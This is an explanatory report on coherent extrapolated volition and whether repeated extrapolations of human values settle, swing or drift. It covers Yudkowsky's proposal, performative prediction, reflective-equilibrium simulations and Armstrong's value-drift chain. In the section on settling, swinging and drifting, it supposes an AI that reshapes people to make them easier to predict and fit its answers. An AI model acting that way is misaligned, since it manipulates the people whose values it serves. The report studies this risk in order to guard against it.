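# Repeated Extrapolation of Human Values: Convergence, Oscillation and Drift

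## What it means to extrapolate people's values again and again

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what people would want if they were better informed, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea because a very powerful AI would need some goal, and people's present wishes look like a poor one, since people get facts wrong, contradict themselves and ask for things they later regret. An AI that acted on extrapolated wishes might avoid some of those errors. It would also change the people whose wishes it had extrapolated, so a calculation repeated some years later would start from a somewhat different population. It is an open question whether a series of such calculations would settle on one answer, swing between several or drift.

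### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known version of the idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which uses the example of a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To find Fred's volition, the helper asks what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

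The imagined Fred here is so close to the real one that the helper hardly notices extrapolating. Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and he might not recognise the man he would become. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, whether or not he knows what a paperclip is.

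Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as when someone would not want a banana if they got one tomorrow but would complain if they didn't get one.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the procedure to all of humanity. It is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference in 10% of people may cancel a weak, muddled one in 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity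 towards a particular future. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, sorts the improvements into three kinds: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding and controlling oneself better. It gives an example of partial agreement in which nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. In that case, it says the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with pizza toppings.

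### Repetition inside a run and between runs

In this report, a run is one complete extrapolation, from studying a population to producing a result the AI acts on. Repetition can happen within a run or between runs, and the two have little in common.

Within a run, the AI can extrapolate Fred in steps instead of going straight to an ideal version of him. It can model a Fred who knows more and thinks faster, ask that Fred what he now means by wisdom, model a Fred who is wiser by that standard, and ask again. This is inner repetition. Yudkowsky describes a process of this sort, adds that the AI should keep track of the growing distance from the real Fred, and thinks the process can reach a steady state. The real Fred doesn't change during the run, so only the model of him can go wrong.

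In outer repetition, the AI acts on the result, real people live with the consequences, and a new run starts from the people they have become. Inner and outer repetition are easy to confuse. For example, the short entry on CEV at the forum LessWrong has the AI "recursively iterate this prediction for humanity as a whole". This is inner repetition, but a reader could take it to mean consulting people again each time.

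Most of the 2004 paper describes a single run, but Yudkowsky noticed that results feed back. He wants CEV to look ahead and check whether something people do now threatens something they will later value. But the AI's own output is one of the main forces shaping that future, so the run would need its own answer as an input. He wrote that he was still working on the order of the steps to avoid an infinite recursion. Arbital gives the same difficulty as one reason not to ask an AI simply to predict what civilizations will think in a thousand years, because what the AI does affects what they will think. Running the extrapolation at intervals is one way to keep a run from needing its own answer. Each run starts with people as they are at the time, including any changes earlier runs caused, so the feedback remains but is spread over time.

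A more ordinary reason to run the calculation again is that people change anyway. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, the turnover of generations and abrupt changes in circumstances as causes, and warns that AI systems that treat values as fixed could hold their users to old ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats changes in the target as a separate problem from choosing the target and from finding out what people want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a programme for AI that supports human flourishing, counts CEV among its forerunners but drops the assumption that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Without such an endpoint, a single run could not produce a final answer.

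### One turn of the outer loop

A turn begins with the base population, the people whose minds the AI extrapolates from. The AI studies them in as much detail as it can manage; Yudkowsky allowed for anything from a full readout of the brain to an approximate model. It extrapolates what they would want, looks for agreement, and then acts. Yudkowsky gives ageing as an example of a feature of the world he would like to see reversed, so suppose the AI finds that people would want ageing to stop, and stops it.

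People who no longer expect to grow old may come to think differently about work, marriage, risk and having children. When the AI runs the extrapolation again, it studies these changed people, and it may find firm agreement on something their former selves would have rejected. The AI then acts on that too. In this feedback loop, each run guides the AI's actions, those actions change people, and the next run extrapolates from the changed people.

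Nobody has run such a loop on human values, but machine learning researchers have studied a simpler loop with the same structure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank refits its model to the new data, the new model changes customers' behaviour again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, describes this process as two alternating steps, in which someone fits a model and then the population shifts in response. The comparison is useful but limited, because a bank can check its predictions against next year's data, and nobody can do that for an extrapolation of what people would want under conditions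 that do not yet hold.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with values. The team trained language models on historical texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of each period. In one test, an AI learns its values from the current stand-in, and the team then trains the stand-in further on the AI's output while also moving it towards the next century. The score depends on how close the stand-ins come to the values in later centuries' texts, measured along 19 dimensions. This is a small version of the complete outer loop, with at most nine steps. The AI learns the preferences that the stand-ins express, which is cruder than working out what they would want on reflection. A language model's response to further training may also be a poor guide to how a person responds to living alongside an AI.

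### What the designer has to choose

One choice is whom to include in the base. Yudkowsky starts from the billions of people alive at the time, and Arbital defends this as a simple line that includes everybody who could object or withdraw support. The base also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. If people's extrapolated wishes favour giving weight to the dead or to animals, the AI can do that later, whereas requiring it from the start would lock in what might be a mistake. A commenter on the entry doubted that the line is so natural. One could instead weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed in future generations.

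The phrase "currently existing people" refers to a different group each time the extrapolation is repeated. After a century, hardly anyone from the original group is left, and the AI has influenced how their successors grew up.

The length of the interval between extrapolations also matters. Yudkowsky does not specify one, and *ProgressGym* uses century-long steps because its texts are grouped by century. If the interval is short, people have had little time to respond to the previous result, and a difference between two results may be mostly modelling error. If it is long, a mistaken result stays in force longer, and more of the population is replaced before the next extrapolation.

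Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want the AI to give "emergency first aid" but not to do humanity's work for it. He pictured a small set of background rules that anyone could learn. He also thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. This restraint between runs weakens the loop, because the less the AI does to people, the less the last result affects the base for the next run.

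*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats this formally for an AI that scores its possible actions by human values. If the AI does all its scoring with the values people hold at a single fixed moment, its model never learns any connection between its actions and changes in those values. The paper proposes scoring each step by the values people held just before it, and ruling out actions that raise the score by making existing people easier to please or by creating new people who are easier to please.

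Finally, the designer must decide whether the procedure itself may change. Yudkowsky insists that it should. The programmers write only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure good enough to find out what procedure people's extrapolated selves would prefer, and the preferred procedure may replace it entirely. He calls this renormalization. It can also change whose values are extrapolated. He would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round, and he admits that a selfish majority could instead vote to exclude everyone but themselves. In his view, a procedure that pools everyone's wishes can hand control to individuals, but a procedure built on separate individuals has no way to rewrite itself into a collective one. Renormalization also makes the loop harder to follow from outside, because if both the people and the method have changed since the last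 run, a new result does not show which of them caused the difference.

### Settling, swinging and drifting

A simple example shows how differently a loop can behave, though nobody's values are a single number. Let x be the result of a run, such as the weight that extrapolated people put on leisure as against achievement. Let the next result be μ + εx, where μ is what people would hold if the AI had left them untouched and ε is how far acting on the last result moves them. People come to want more of what the AI has given them if ε is positive, and react against it if ε is negative. Take μ = 1 and start from x = 0.

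| ε | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | settles towards 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | swings less and less, towards 0.67 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | swings without end |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | keeps rising |

Convergence means successive results approach a single value, as when ε is 0.5 or −0.5. Oscillation means they swing back and forth. The swings shrink when ε is −0.5 and continue forever when it is −1. Yudkowsky's muddled banana-eater would be an example of endless oscillation, since whatever he gets makes him want the opposite. Drift means the results keep moving away from the starting point without settling, as when ε is 1.

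A fixed point is a result that, once acted on, leads the next run to give the same result. Here it must satisfy x = μ + εx, which gives x = μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 1, the fixed point is 2 for ε = 0.5, and there is none for ε = 1. An attractor is a fixed point or a cycle that many different starting points lead to. For ε = 0.5, the value 2 is an attractor. A loop that starts at 10, for example, goes to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. For ε = −1, the fixed point is 0.5, but only a loop that starts there stays there. A loop that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.8, then back to 0.2. Each run multiplies the gap between the result and the fixed point by ε, so a loop that starts elsewhere settles only if ε lies between −1 and 1.

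The formula leaves out a lot, most obviously memory. Each new result depends on the last one and on an unchanging μ, as if people returned to their original state between runs and then reacted to the latest result. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that basic performative prediction has the same feature, but real people would carry the effects of every earlier run with them.

With ε at 0.5, the loop settles at 2, twice what people would have held had the AI left them alone. The runs agree because the AI has changed people to fit its answer. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which a forecaster's score for a biased coin shifts the coin's bias. Refitting leads to a stable score of μ/(1 − ε), but the score with the smallest average error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.25, the stable score is about 0.27 and the best one is 0.4. The higher score has a smaller error because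 it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. An AI that judged its extrapolations by how well they fitted the people they had influenced would have the same reason to make people more predictable.

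## The case that repeated runs settle down

The argument that repeated runs settle starts with people's views about how they ought to be consulted. If someone dislikes how an AI works out their wishes, that dislike is itself a wish, and a good enough method would pick it up. So an early run can contain mistakes as long as it is good enough to make the next one better, and the corrections should shrink as fewer faults remain.

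### A first procedure that asks for a better one

Yudkowsky built this into CEV through renormalization, which lets the first procedure replace itself. At three levels of generality, the programmers can ask humanity what method of extrapolation people would want, what the code of a benevolent AI should look like, or what code humanity wants to run. The answer might not be a method of extrapolation, or even a benevolent AI.

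Engineers must still define the first procedure exactly, and it must handle extremely complex questions, because a procedure that misunderstands people can't find out what they would replace it with. Yudkowsky compares this with building an AI just clever enough to improve its own code. The comparison is imperfect because such an AI can time its new version on a task to see whether it runs faster, while only the old extrapolation procedure can evaluate its replacement. A fault in how the old procedure reads people's wishes therefore also affects which changes it counts as improvements.

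Yudkowsky first proposed that CEV should need wide agreement before steering humanity anywhere. By the end of his paper, he thought this rule might keep people stuck near the programmers' first guess, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it takes a compromise. He now wanted a position that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the initial procedure. This probably makes early settling less likely. A procedure that is hard to change would settle quickly, close to where its programmers left it, while one that is easy to change can escape a bad start but can also make bigger jumps.

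### Climbing from the present self

Yudkowsky argues that extrapolating Fred in steps need not be circular, even though the AI can't model a wiser Fred without a definition of wisdom, and it seems that only a wiser Fred could supply one. He contrasts wisdom with a made-up quality, being "flongy". Nobody can ask what definition of flongy they would choose if they were flongier, because the question already needs the definition. But someone can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, since neither improvement depends on a definition of wisdom. The order of evaluation cannot be recursive, Yudkowsky writes, but it "can iterate into a steady state". The extrapolation has to start from Fred's present self, and the AI treats later stages as less reliable.

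The paper doesn't prove that repeated extrapolation reaches a steady state, but it gives reasons to expect people to agree more as they improve. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, some from poor solutions to problems, and some from impulses people would rather not have, and extrapolation reduces all of these. Yudkowsky also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. If factual error and muddle also cause the differences between runs, repeated runs should come closer together too.

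Yudkowsky also expected CEV to become unnecessary. As people learn more and grow wiser, their actual choices should come closer to those of their extrapolated selves, until the AI can go by their direct votes. The loop would then end because extrapolation would add nothing. But votes could also match the extrapolation for the wrong reason, if the AI's earlier actions had shaped people to fit its predictions.

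*Humanity as an entity* (Novikov 2022) gives a different reason for stopping. Novikov proposes an AI that holds a model of human values, with no built-in coherence or extrapolation. When it found a contradiction in those values, it would use the same model to work out how people would want such contradictions resolved. He argues that people today would want some extrapolation, because they hold false beliefs and their disagreements cause suffering. Once most of that suffering was gone, they would want the extrapolation to stop, because more reflection would remove some of the contradictions that make them who they are, and they would rather learn at their own pace than be given the answer.

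In Novikov's version, the process stops when people ask it to, even if another round would change the answer. He accepts that the AI needs some starting rule for resolving conflicts, and that its initial design affects where it ends up, "if it ever converges".

### When the answer is unclear

Yudkowsky's rule that the AI leaves options open where people haven't yet decided makes it easier for repeated runs to settle, because they only have to agree on the matters the AI acts on. He did not claim that every question has an answer the AI can find.

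Yudkowsky argues that a young AI must not guess if the spread and muddle grow too large. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He accepts "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'" as a possible result. He would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try one other order of steps before giving up. Searching through many procedures until one produced agreement would amount to choosing the answer.

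These safeguards respond to unpredictable or contradictory results, but a drifting loop need not produce either. When ε is 1 in the simple formula x → μ + εx, the results run 1, 2, 3, 4. Each run is clear on its own, so a check for confusion within a run would find nothing wrong. The AI also cannot keep calling a programmer forever, because Yudkowsky expects the programmers to eventually set it irrevocably in motion and have no further special role.

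### Several places to settle

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky doubts that there is only one endpoint. He writes that different acceptable first procedures may fall into "different self-consistent attractors", or may all reach much the same place. If there are several endpoints, the AI could survey them and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one stands out. If none does, he is content with any of them, as long as people end up in what he calls a Nice Place to Live. The programmers' choices may then affect humanity's whole future, but he says a bird chirping at their window may too.

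That reply gives up the claim that every start leads to the same end and relies on the ends being good. But each attractor is the best one by its own standard, so meeting that standard can't show that it is good. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people are kind, or become kind when extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to leave the 20% out, or to make sure they grow up selfish. He calls this "a real possibility" and refuses to rig the procedure against it, because programmers who choose the outcome have in effect taken over the world.

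Yudkowsky's main protection is a possible Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts running permanently, and approve or reject it. With repeated runs, that single review would also have to cover the results of every later run.

The hope that repeated runs settle down contains three claims: the runs reach a steady state, they reach the same one from different starts, and that state is good. The first can be true when the other two are false, and even a steady state reached from every start could be bad.

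### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have long relied on a process much like the one inside a run. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts judgements about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, and *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) traces the method's popularity to how well it matches what philosophers already tend to do. But *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on LessWrong, points out that one person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or might wander among them without stopping.

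Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the process into a computer model. An agent considers seven sentences and can accept, reject or leave open each one. A fixed list of valid arguments says which sentences imply or contradict which others. The agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts or rejects, and a theory, which is a set of principles drawn from the same sentences. The model scores each combination by

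Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness measures how well the original commitments survive. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The agent finds the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

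Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives the example of an agent who starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five. The agent then adopts the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second, so the agent comes to believe that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

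In this model, the process always stops. Neither step can lower the score, and there are only finitely many combinations, so the score can't keep rising. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points, and in 95% of them it ended in a state with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights instead, the figure was 88%. The process sometimes misses the highest score because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and reaching a better combination may require changing both at once.

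In one worked case from Beisbart and colleagues, a small change decides where the agent ends up. Two of the seven sentences, P and Q, are principles that contradict each other. The agent starts with five commitments, which P and Q explain equally well. A random choice breaks the tie, and the two possible endings agree on only one of the seven sentences. Reversing one of the five starting commitments removed the tie, and the agent ended up with P. If an AI's actions led people to reverse that one judgement before the next run, the AI would have determined which principle the run adopted.

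The proof that the process stops applies to one run and assumes a fixed scoring rule that always measures faithfulness against the agent's original commitments. If the agent ran the process again from the commitments it had settled on, and these matched its theory exactly, nothing would need to change, because fit and faithfulness would already be perfect. So in this model repetition does no harm by itself. But in the outer loop the AI acts between runs, people change, and the next run measures faithfulness against their new commitments. A score that rises within every run may then not be a good measure of progress over ten of them. Mathematicians have proved convergence for some populations that react to predictions, but the proofs assume a limit on how strongly people react.

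Freivogel used the same model to test whether different starting points lead to the same result. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and gave each one two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 set-ups. He counted only full equilibria, in which the state has the highest possible score and the commitments match the theory's consequences exactly.

| What Freivogel counted | Result |
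|---|---|
| Set-ups that reached at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| Of those, set-ups with only one possible ending | 10,440 (77%) |
| Pairs of starts, each with one possible ending, that shared it | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |
| Pairs of commitments compatible with each other before the process | 7% |
| Pairs of commitments compatible with each other after it | 31% |

A single agent usually had only one possible endpoint, but two agents with the same arguments and different starting commitments reached the same endpoint only about a quarter of the time. Even the 77% is somewhat high, because it excludes set-ups that never reached a full equilibrium, and Freivogel chose the weights to make full equilibria common.

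Part of the rise in compatibility from 7% to 31% came from each agent removing contradictions from its own commitments, which doesn't show the two agents moving towards each other. Two sets of commitments count as compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The random starting commitments often contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with everything. A sentence-by-sentence measure of similarity shows that the agents did move closer together, but only slightly.

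Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible non-empty sets of starting commitments on 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starts led to a full equilibrium, and these reached about 22 different endings. He takes this large reduction as an answer to critics who say reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Yet for each of the 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in at least one ending and rejected in at least one other. He concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified answers.

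His agents never talk to each other, but people would. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which each member was certain to reach an equilibrium. They found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the members deliberated.

The simulations give good support to the claim that reflection from a fixed starting point settles, but much weaker support to the claim that the result doesn't depend on the starting point. They can't test whether the final views are good, because "best" in these models means the highest score, and the score rewards tidy principles and staying close to the starting views, whatever those are.

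### Preferences that favour the present state

Simulated reflection leaves out how living with a result changes people. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker addressed such changes, arguing that if people's preferences adapt in favour of the state they are in, successive improvements cannot lead back to an earlier state.

In a strong version of the condition, moving to a state never lowers its ranking against any alternative. Suppose people also move only to states they prefer at the time. They start in state A, prefer B, and move. In B, they still prefer B to A. They then discover C and prefer it to B, so they also prefer it to A. Moving to C doesn't reverse either preference. At every stage they prefer their current state to all earlier ones, so they never go back. A man who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one violates the condition and can cycle forever.

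A weaker condition isn't always enough to make runs settle down. Suppose we require only that people prefer each new state to the one they just left. In A they might rank B first, then A, then C. In B they might rank C first, then B, then A. In C they might rank A first, then C, then B. People see every move as an improvement, yet after three moves they are back in A.

The strong condition also has a consequence that helps the optimists. If people in B prefer C to B, then people in A can't have preferred B to C, because moving to B would have preserved that preference. So people in A already liked C at least as much as B, and since they preferred B to A, they also preferred C to A. The same reasoning works for a chain of any length, so the people at the start would prefer every later state to their own. That would rule out a chain of changes that wins approval at every step but ends somewhere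 the first people would have rejected, a worry the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has pressed.

But the condition gets this result by excluding acquired tastes for something new. If ending ageing led people to want a further change that they would have refused before, moving to the ageless state would have made them rank it lower relative to that change. Such effects make the feedback loop a concern, and nothing guarantees that real preferences avoid them.

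Even where the condition holds, people's preferences can fail to settle without going in circles. People who always want slightly more leisure than they have never return to an earlier state and never stop. If the number of states is finite, they must stop somewhere, but not necessarily in a good state. Suppose people in A rank D first, then B, then A, and the AI offers them B first. After some years in B, they like it best and turn D down. By their original preferences, they are better off than in A but have missed the state they most wanted. The more strongly people adapt, the more states they would be content to stay in, so their contentment is weaker evidence that the AI chose well.

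### Starting with people from the past

People who discuss CEV have proposed testing more directly whether the starting point matters, by running the procedure on people from different eras. If people from 1300 and people alive today ended up with the same extrapolated wishes, that would be strong evidence that reflection leads people towards the same values. If they didn't, then on one view either the procedure doesn't work or human values aren't coherent enough for it to be worth trying.

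To judge whether different eras would agree, we have to compare their people after extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, where even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is sure that something about the far future would horrify us too. These reactions are weak evidence about extrapolated values, because the people of 1800 might have thought differently after learning and reflecting more. When people change their minds on reflection, they can often give reasons that would have moved their former selves. This gives us grounds to expect the eras to agree, though weaker ones if most of the agreement we see today comes from people copying each other.

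Failing the test might not rule out CEV. Suppose morality grows partly by accident, and people permanently decide in one period that death is bad and in a later period that pleasure is good. Extrapolating the earlier people's values would miss the later change, but extrapolating the values of people today could still capture everything they care about. The obvious reply is that, by our standards, the earlier people would then have done better to let history take its course than to run CEV. The same may be true of us by the standards of people who haven't been born yet.

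Repeating the extrapolation at intervals would let it take later accidents into account, provided the AI interfered little enough for them to happen. But the results would then keep changing for as long as morality did.

A milder form of the test is to extrapolate past people only part of the way and see whether they move towards the values people later held. This treats later values as the right answer, so it can't show whether values improved over history. The test also needs evidence of what past people valued, and what survives from the people of 1300 is mostly writing by a literate few. The language models that Qiu and colleagues trained on each century's texts are the closest stand-ins for past people, but they learned from the same narrow record.

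## The case that repeated runs drift

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) objects mainly to the "extrapolated" part of CEV. He can imagine a series of changes that he would want at each stage but that ends with values he now finds appalling, so he sees no reason to trust his own extrapolated wishes, let alone humanity's. People who expect repeated runs to settle usually trust each step because the people taking it approve of it, and Armstrong doubts that this approval is enough.

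### Seven versions of one person

The series starts with Armstrong as he is, and each version chooses the values of the next.

| Version | What he values | What he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | What he values now | To be more altruistic towards other people |
| Armstrong 2 | Other people, more than before | To be perfectly altruistic towards humans, and kinder to animals |
| Armstrong 3 | All humans equally, and animals somewhat | To value all sentient creatures equally, since he can't justify the difference |
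| Armstrong 4 | All sentient creatures | To value all living things, since sentience has no clear definition |
| Armstrong 5 | All living things | To value everything worthwhile, including art, since viruses blur the line between living and non-living |
| Armstrong 6 | Everything worthwhile | To value everything, since there may be beauty in anything |
| Armstrong 7 | Everything | To destroy all life, since animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, and to preserve the remaining objects in stasis |

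Armstrong doesn't claim that this would happen, only that it could. He mentions other possible endings, such as caring about nothing. He doesn't think Armstrong 7's values deserve credit merely because they developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. He considers the objection that Armstrong 7, unlike a torture victim, got there by a path that Armstrong 1 wanted to follow. He answers that, now that he knows where the path leads, he must change it. He isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives or learning more, all of which sound good to him, but he thinks he would have to give up something.

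### Approval from one step to the next

Each version of a person can approve of the next while the first version rejects the last. Approval differs in this way from height, where if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl.

Suppose that a population's values are a point on a line, and that people accept any shift of up to 1 unit, reject any shift of more than 3, and are undecided about shifts in between. They start at 0, and each run moves them 1 unit, which they accept. After four runs they are at 4, a position they would have rejected at the start.

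Smaller equal steps only delay this. With steps of half a unit, the population crosses the line on the seventh run instead of the fourth. The chain stays within bounds if the steps shrink fast enough. For example, if the first step is 1 and each later step is at most two-thirds of the one before, the total never exceeds 3. Steps in random directions would also usually take longer to get that far. Armstrong's versions go a long way because each one repeats the same reasoning, finding a boundary unclear and moving it outwards.

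This chain breaks von Weizsäcker's strong condition, because people at 0 prefer 3 to 4, but once they live at 3 they prefer 4. Someone who thinks such a reversal can't happen has no reason to fear this kind of drift.

The title of Armstrong's post alludes to a story in Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could give the money to charity and would still be very peaceful, and the offer is repeated. At every stage, Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous but no more, so he initially plans to stop after five pills. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original reluctance, and he is now content to go down to 90%. He keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

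Each of Armstrong's versions changes its values because it thinks the new ones are better, which is a risk within a run. Gandhi's values change as a side effect of getting something else he wants, which is closer to what could happen between runs. For example, people might ask an AI to end ageing and, once ageless, come to care less about children without anyone having decided to. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how to change them. That describes renormalization fairly well, since the extrapolation procedure rewrites itself.

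Drift between runs would also be harder to notice than drift within one. During a run, the AI can still ask the real Armstrong what he thinks of Armstrong 7. After several runs on a real population, the people who would have refused the result have changed their minds or died, so the population could accept it without any living person objecting.

### Which step was wrong?

Several commenters thought the chain contained a mistake but disagreed about where. Manfred blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve what Armstrong cares about. Bartimaeus blamed the fourth, since an unclear boundary around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. Moridinamael pointed to the fifth, where deciding to value all worthwhile things amounts to deciding to value all valuable things. Lukstafi thought only the last step was outright wrong.

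Yudkowsky said that he would show the chain to the AI as an example of what CEV shouldn't do. In his imagined exchange, the AI notes the example, then asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Another commenter, cousin_it, continued the exchange with the human asking the AI to make him a little smarter because he isn't smart enough to answer. The AI then asks him for a rule that picks out the safe upgrades.

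These readers all knew how the story ended and still couldn't agree on which step was bad. During a real series of runs, people would have to find the bad step without knowing the ending. Armstrong says the example is only an illustration and invites doubtful readers to substitute a value drift of their own. Still, the errors weaken the example as evidence, because a chain of poor arguments shows only that careless extrapolation can drift. Moridinamael expects the later versions to be better at spotting such mistakes, because each is supposed to be cleverer than the one before.

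Another commenter, Larks, suggested a more general explanation. Extrapolation changes a person's ordinary desires to fit their wishes about what kind of person to be, whereas reflective equilibrium adjusts both until they fit together. Under reflective equilibrium, Armstrong 3's greater concern for a child than for a mouse would count against the principle that treats them alike. Larks expects reflective equilibrium to change people much less. It would also leave more of a bigot's prejudices in place, since those would count as evidence too.

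### Growth that looks like drift

Lukas Gloor's reply to Armstrong would apply even to a chain without mistakes. He imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give rights to black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man is right about where the argument leads, but he is wrong to treat that as an objection. In Gloor's view, Armstrong 1 should have no say in the final result until he has gone through all the arguments, because his own values may have consequences he hasn't noticed, some of them even stranger. Gloor agrees that this chain must have gone wrong, but because of the reasoning in its steps, not because of its conclusion.

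Vratko Polak offered a similar comparison with children who foresee that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play. They don't want this, so they look for a safe solution to the problem of growing up. CAE_Jones doubted the comparison, arguing that adults worry about work mostly out of necessity, and that biology and social expectations explain the change better than greater intelligence does. If so, growing up is a mixture of learning and being moulded, and people's approval of their adult selves doesn't show which changes came from learning.

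People's later approval of a change in values is generally weak evidence that the change was good. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. He points out that someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. So people who later call a change progress would probably do so even if it was drift.

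In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that "right" refers to a fixed standard, not to whatever one's future self happens to want. If a pill made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. This supports Armstrong's refusal to give later values credit just because they are later. But Yudkowsky's standard also includes arguments he hasn't yet heard that would persuade him, which supports Gloor. To apply the standard to a chain, one has to know which steps resemble a pill and which resemble an argument. Yudkowsky thinks that people who knew all the facts and had a million years to think might be much closer to agreement than they are today, but he allows that they might not be.

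### Limits on how far the chain can go

Suppose people always want to be one unit further along than they are. The remedies that commenters proposed have different effects on such a population if it starts at 0.

| Rule | Where the population stops |
|---|---|
| No limit | It doesn't stop |
| The original population must approve each new position | 1 |
| The original population can veto positions it rejects | 3 |
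| The original population looks at the whole path first, and accepts or refuses all of it | 0 |
| No more than two runs | 2 |

Moridinamael thought that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already included something like the original population's approval. Armstrong 1, the original Armstrong, would approve each revision after hearing the new version argue for it. The AI never has to delete Armstrong 1, who remains the standard of comparison. Armstrong himself prefers something closer to a veto, since he wants his initial values to dominate only when there is a large conflict.

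Nigerweiss proposed that the AI treat a change to its picture of someone's values like any other action and predict everything that would follow, including later changes of values. If the person as they are now would dislike the outcome, the AI wouldn't make the first change. This would keep Armstrong 1 where he is, but it would also stop the people at 0 from moving to 1, which they would welcome. Alexander finds the same refusal odd in Gandhi's case, because a Gandhi who had taken one pill might behave almost exactly like the original. The AI would also have to predict the results of its own later runs, and acting on a prediction may make it false.

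Gandhi can do better if he takes a few pills and binds himself to stop. Alexander suggests he swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that holds because someone credibly committed to it beforehand. The friend must then hold out against Gandhi, who by then sincerely believes the line is in the wrong place. For a population, the AI would have to play the friend's part, and the fence would fail if renormalization let the changed population remove it.

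A veto blocks growth as well as drift. Nigerweiss gives the example of a profoundly racist person, who would never accept a version of his values that had lost its racism through better information and clearer thinking. The same goes for the devoutly religious. In the table, if the people at 0 would have good reason to be at 5 once they understood more, every rule that stops them from drifting to 4 also stops them from reaching 5 by learning.

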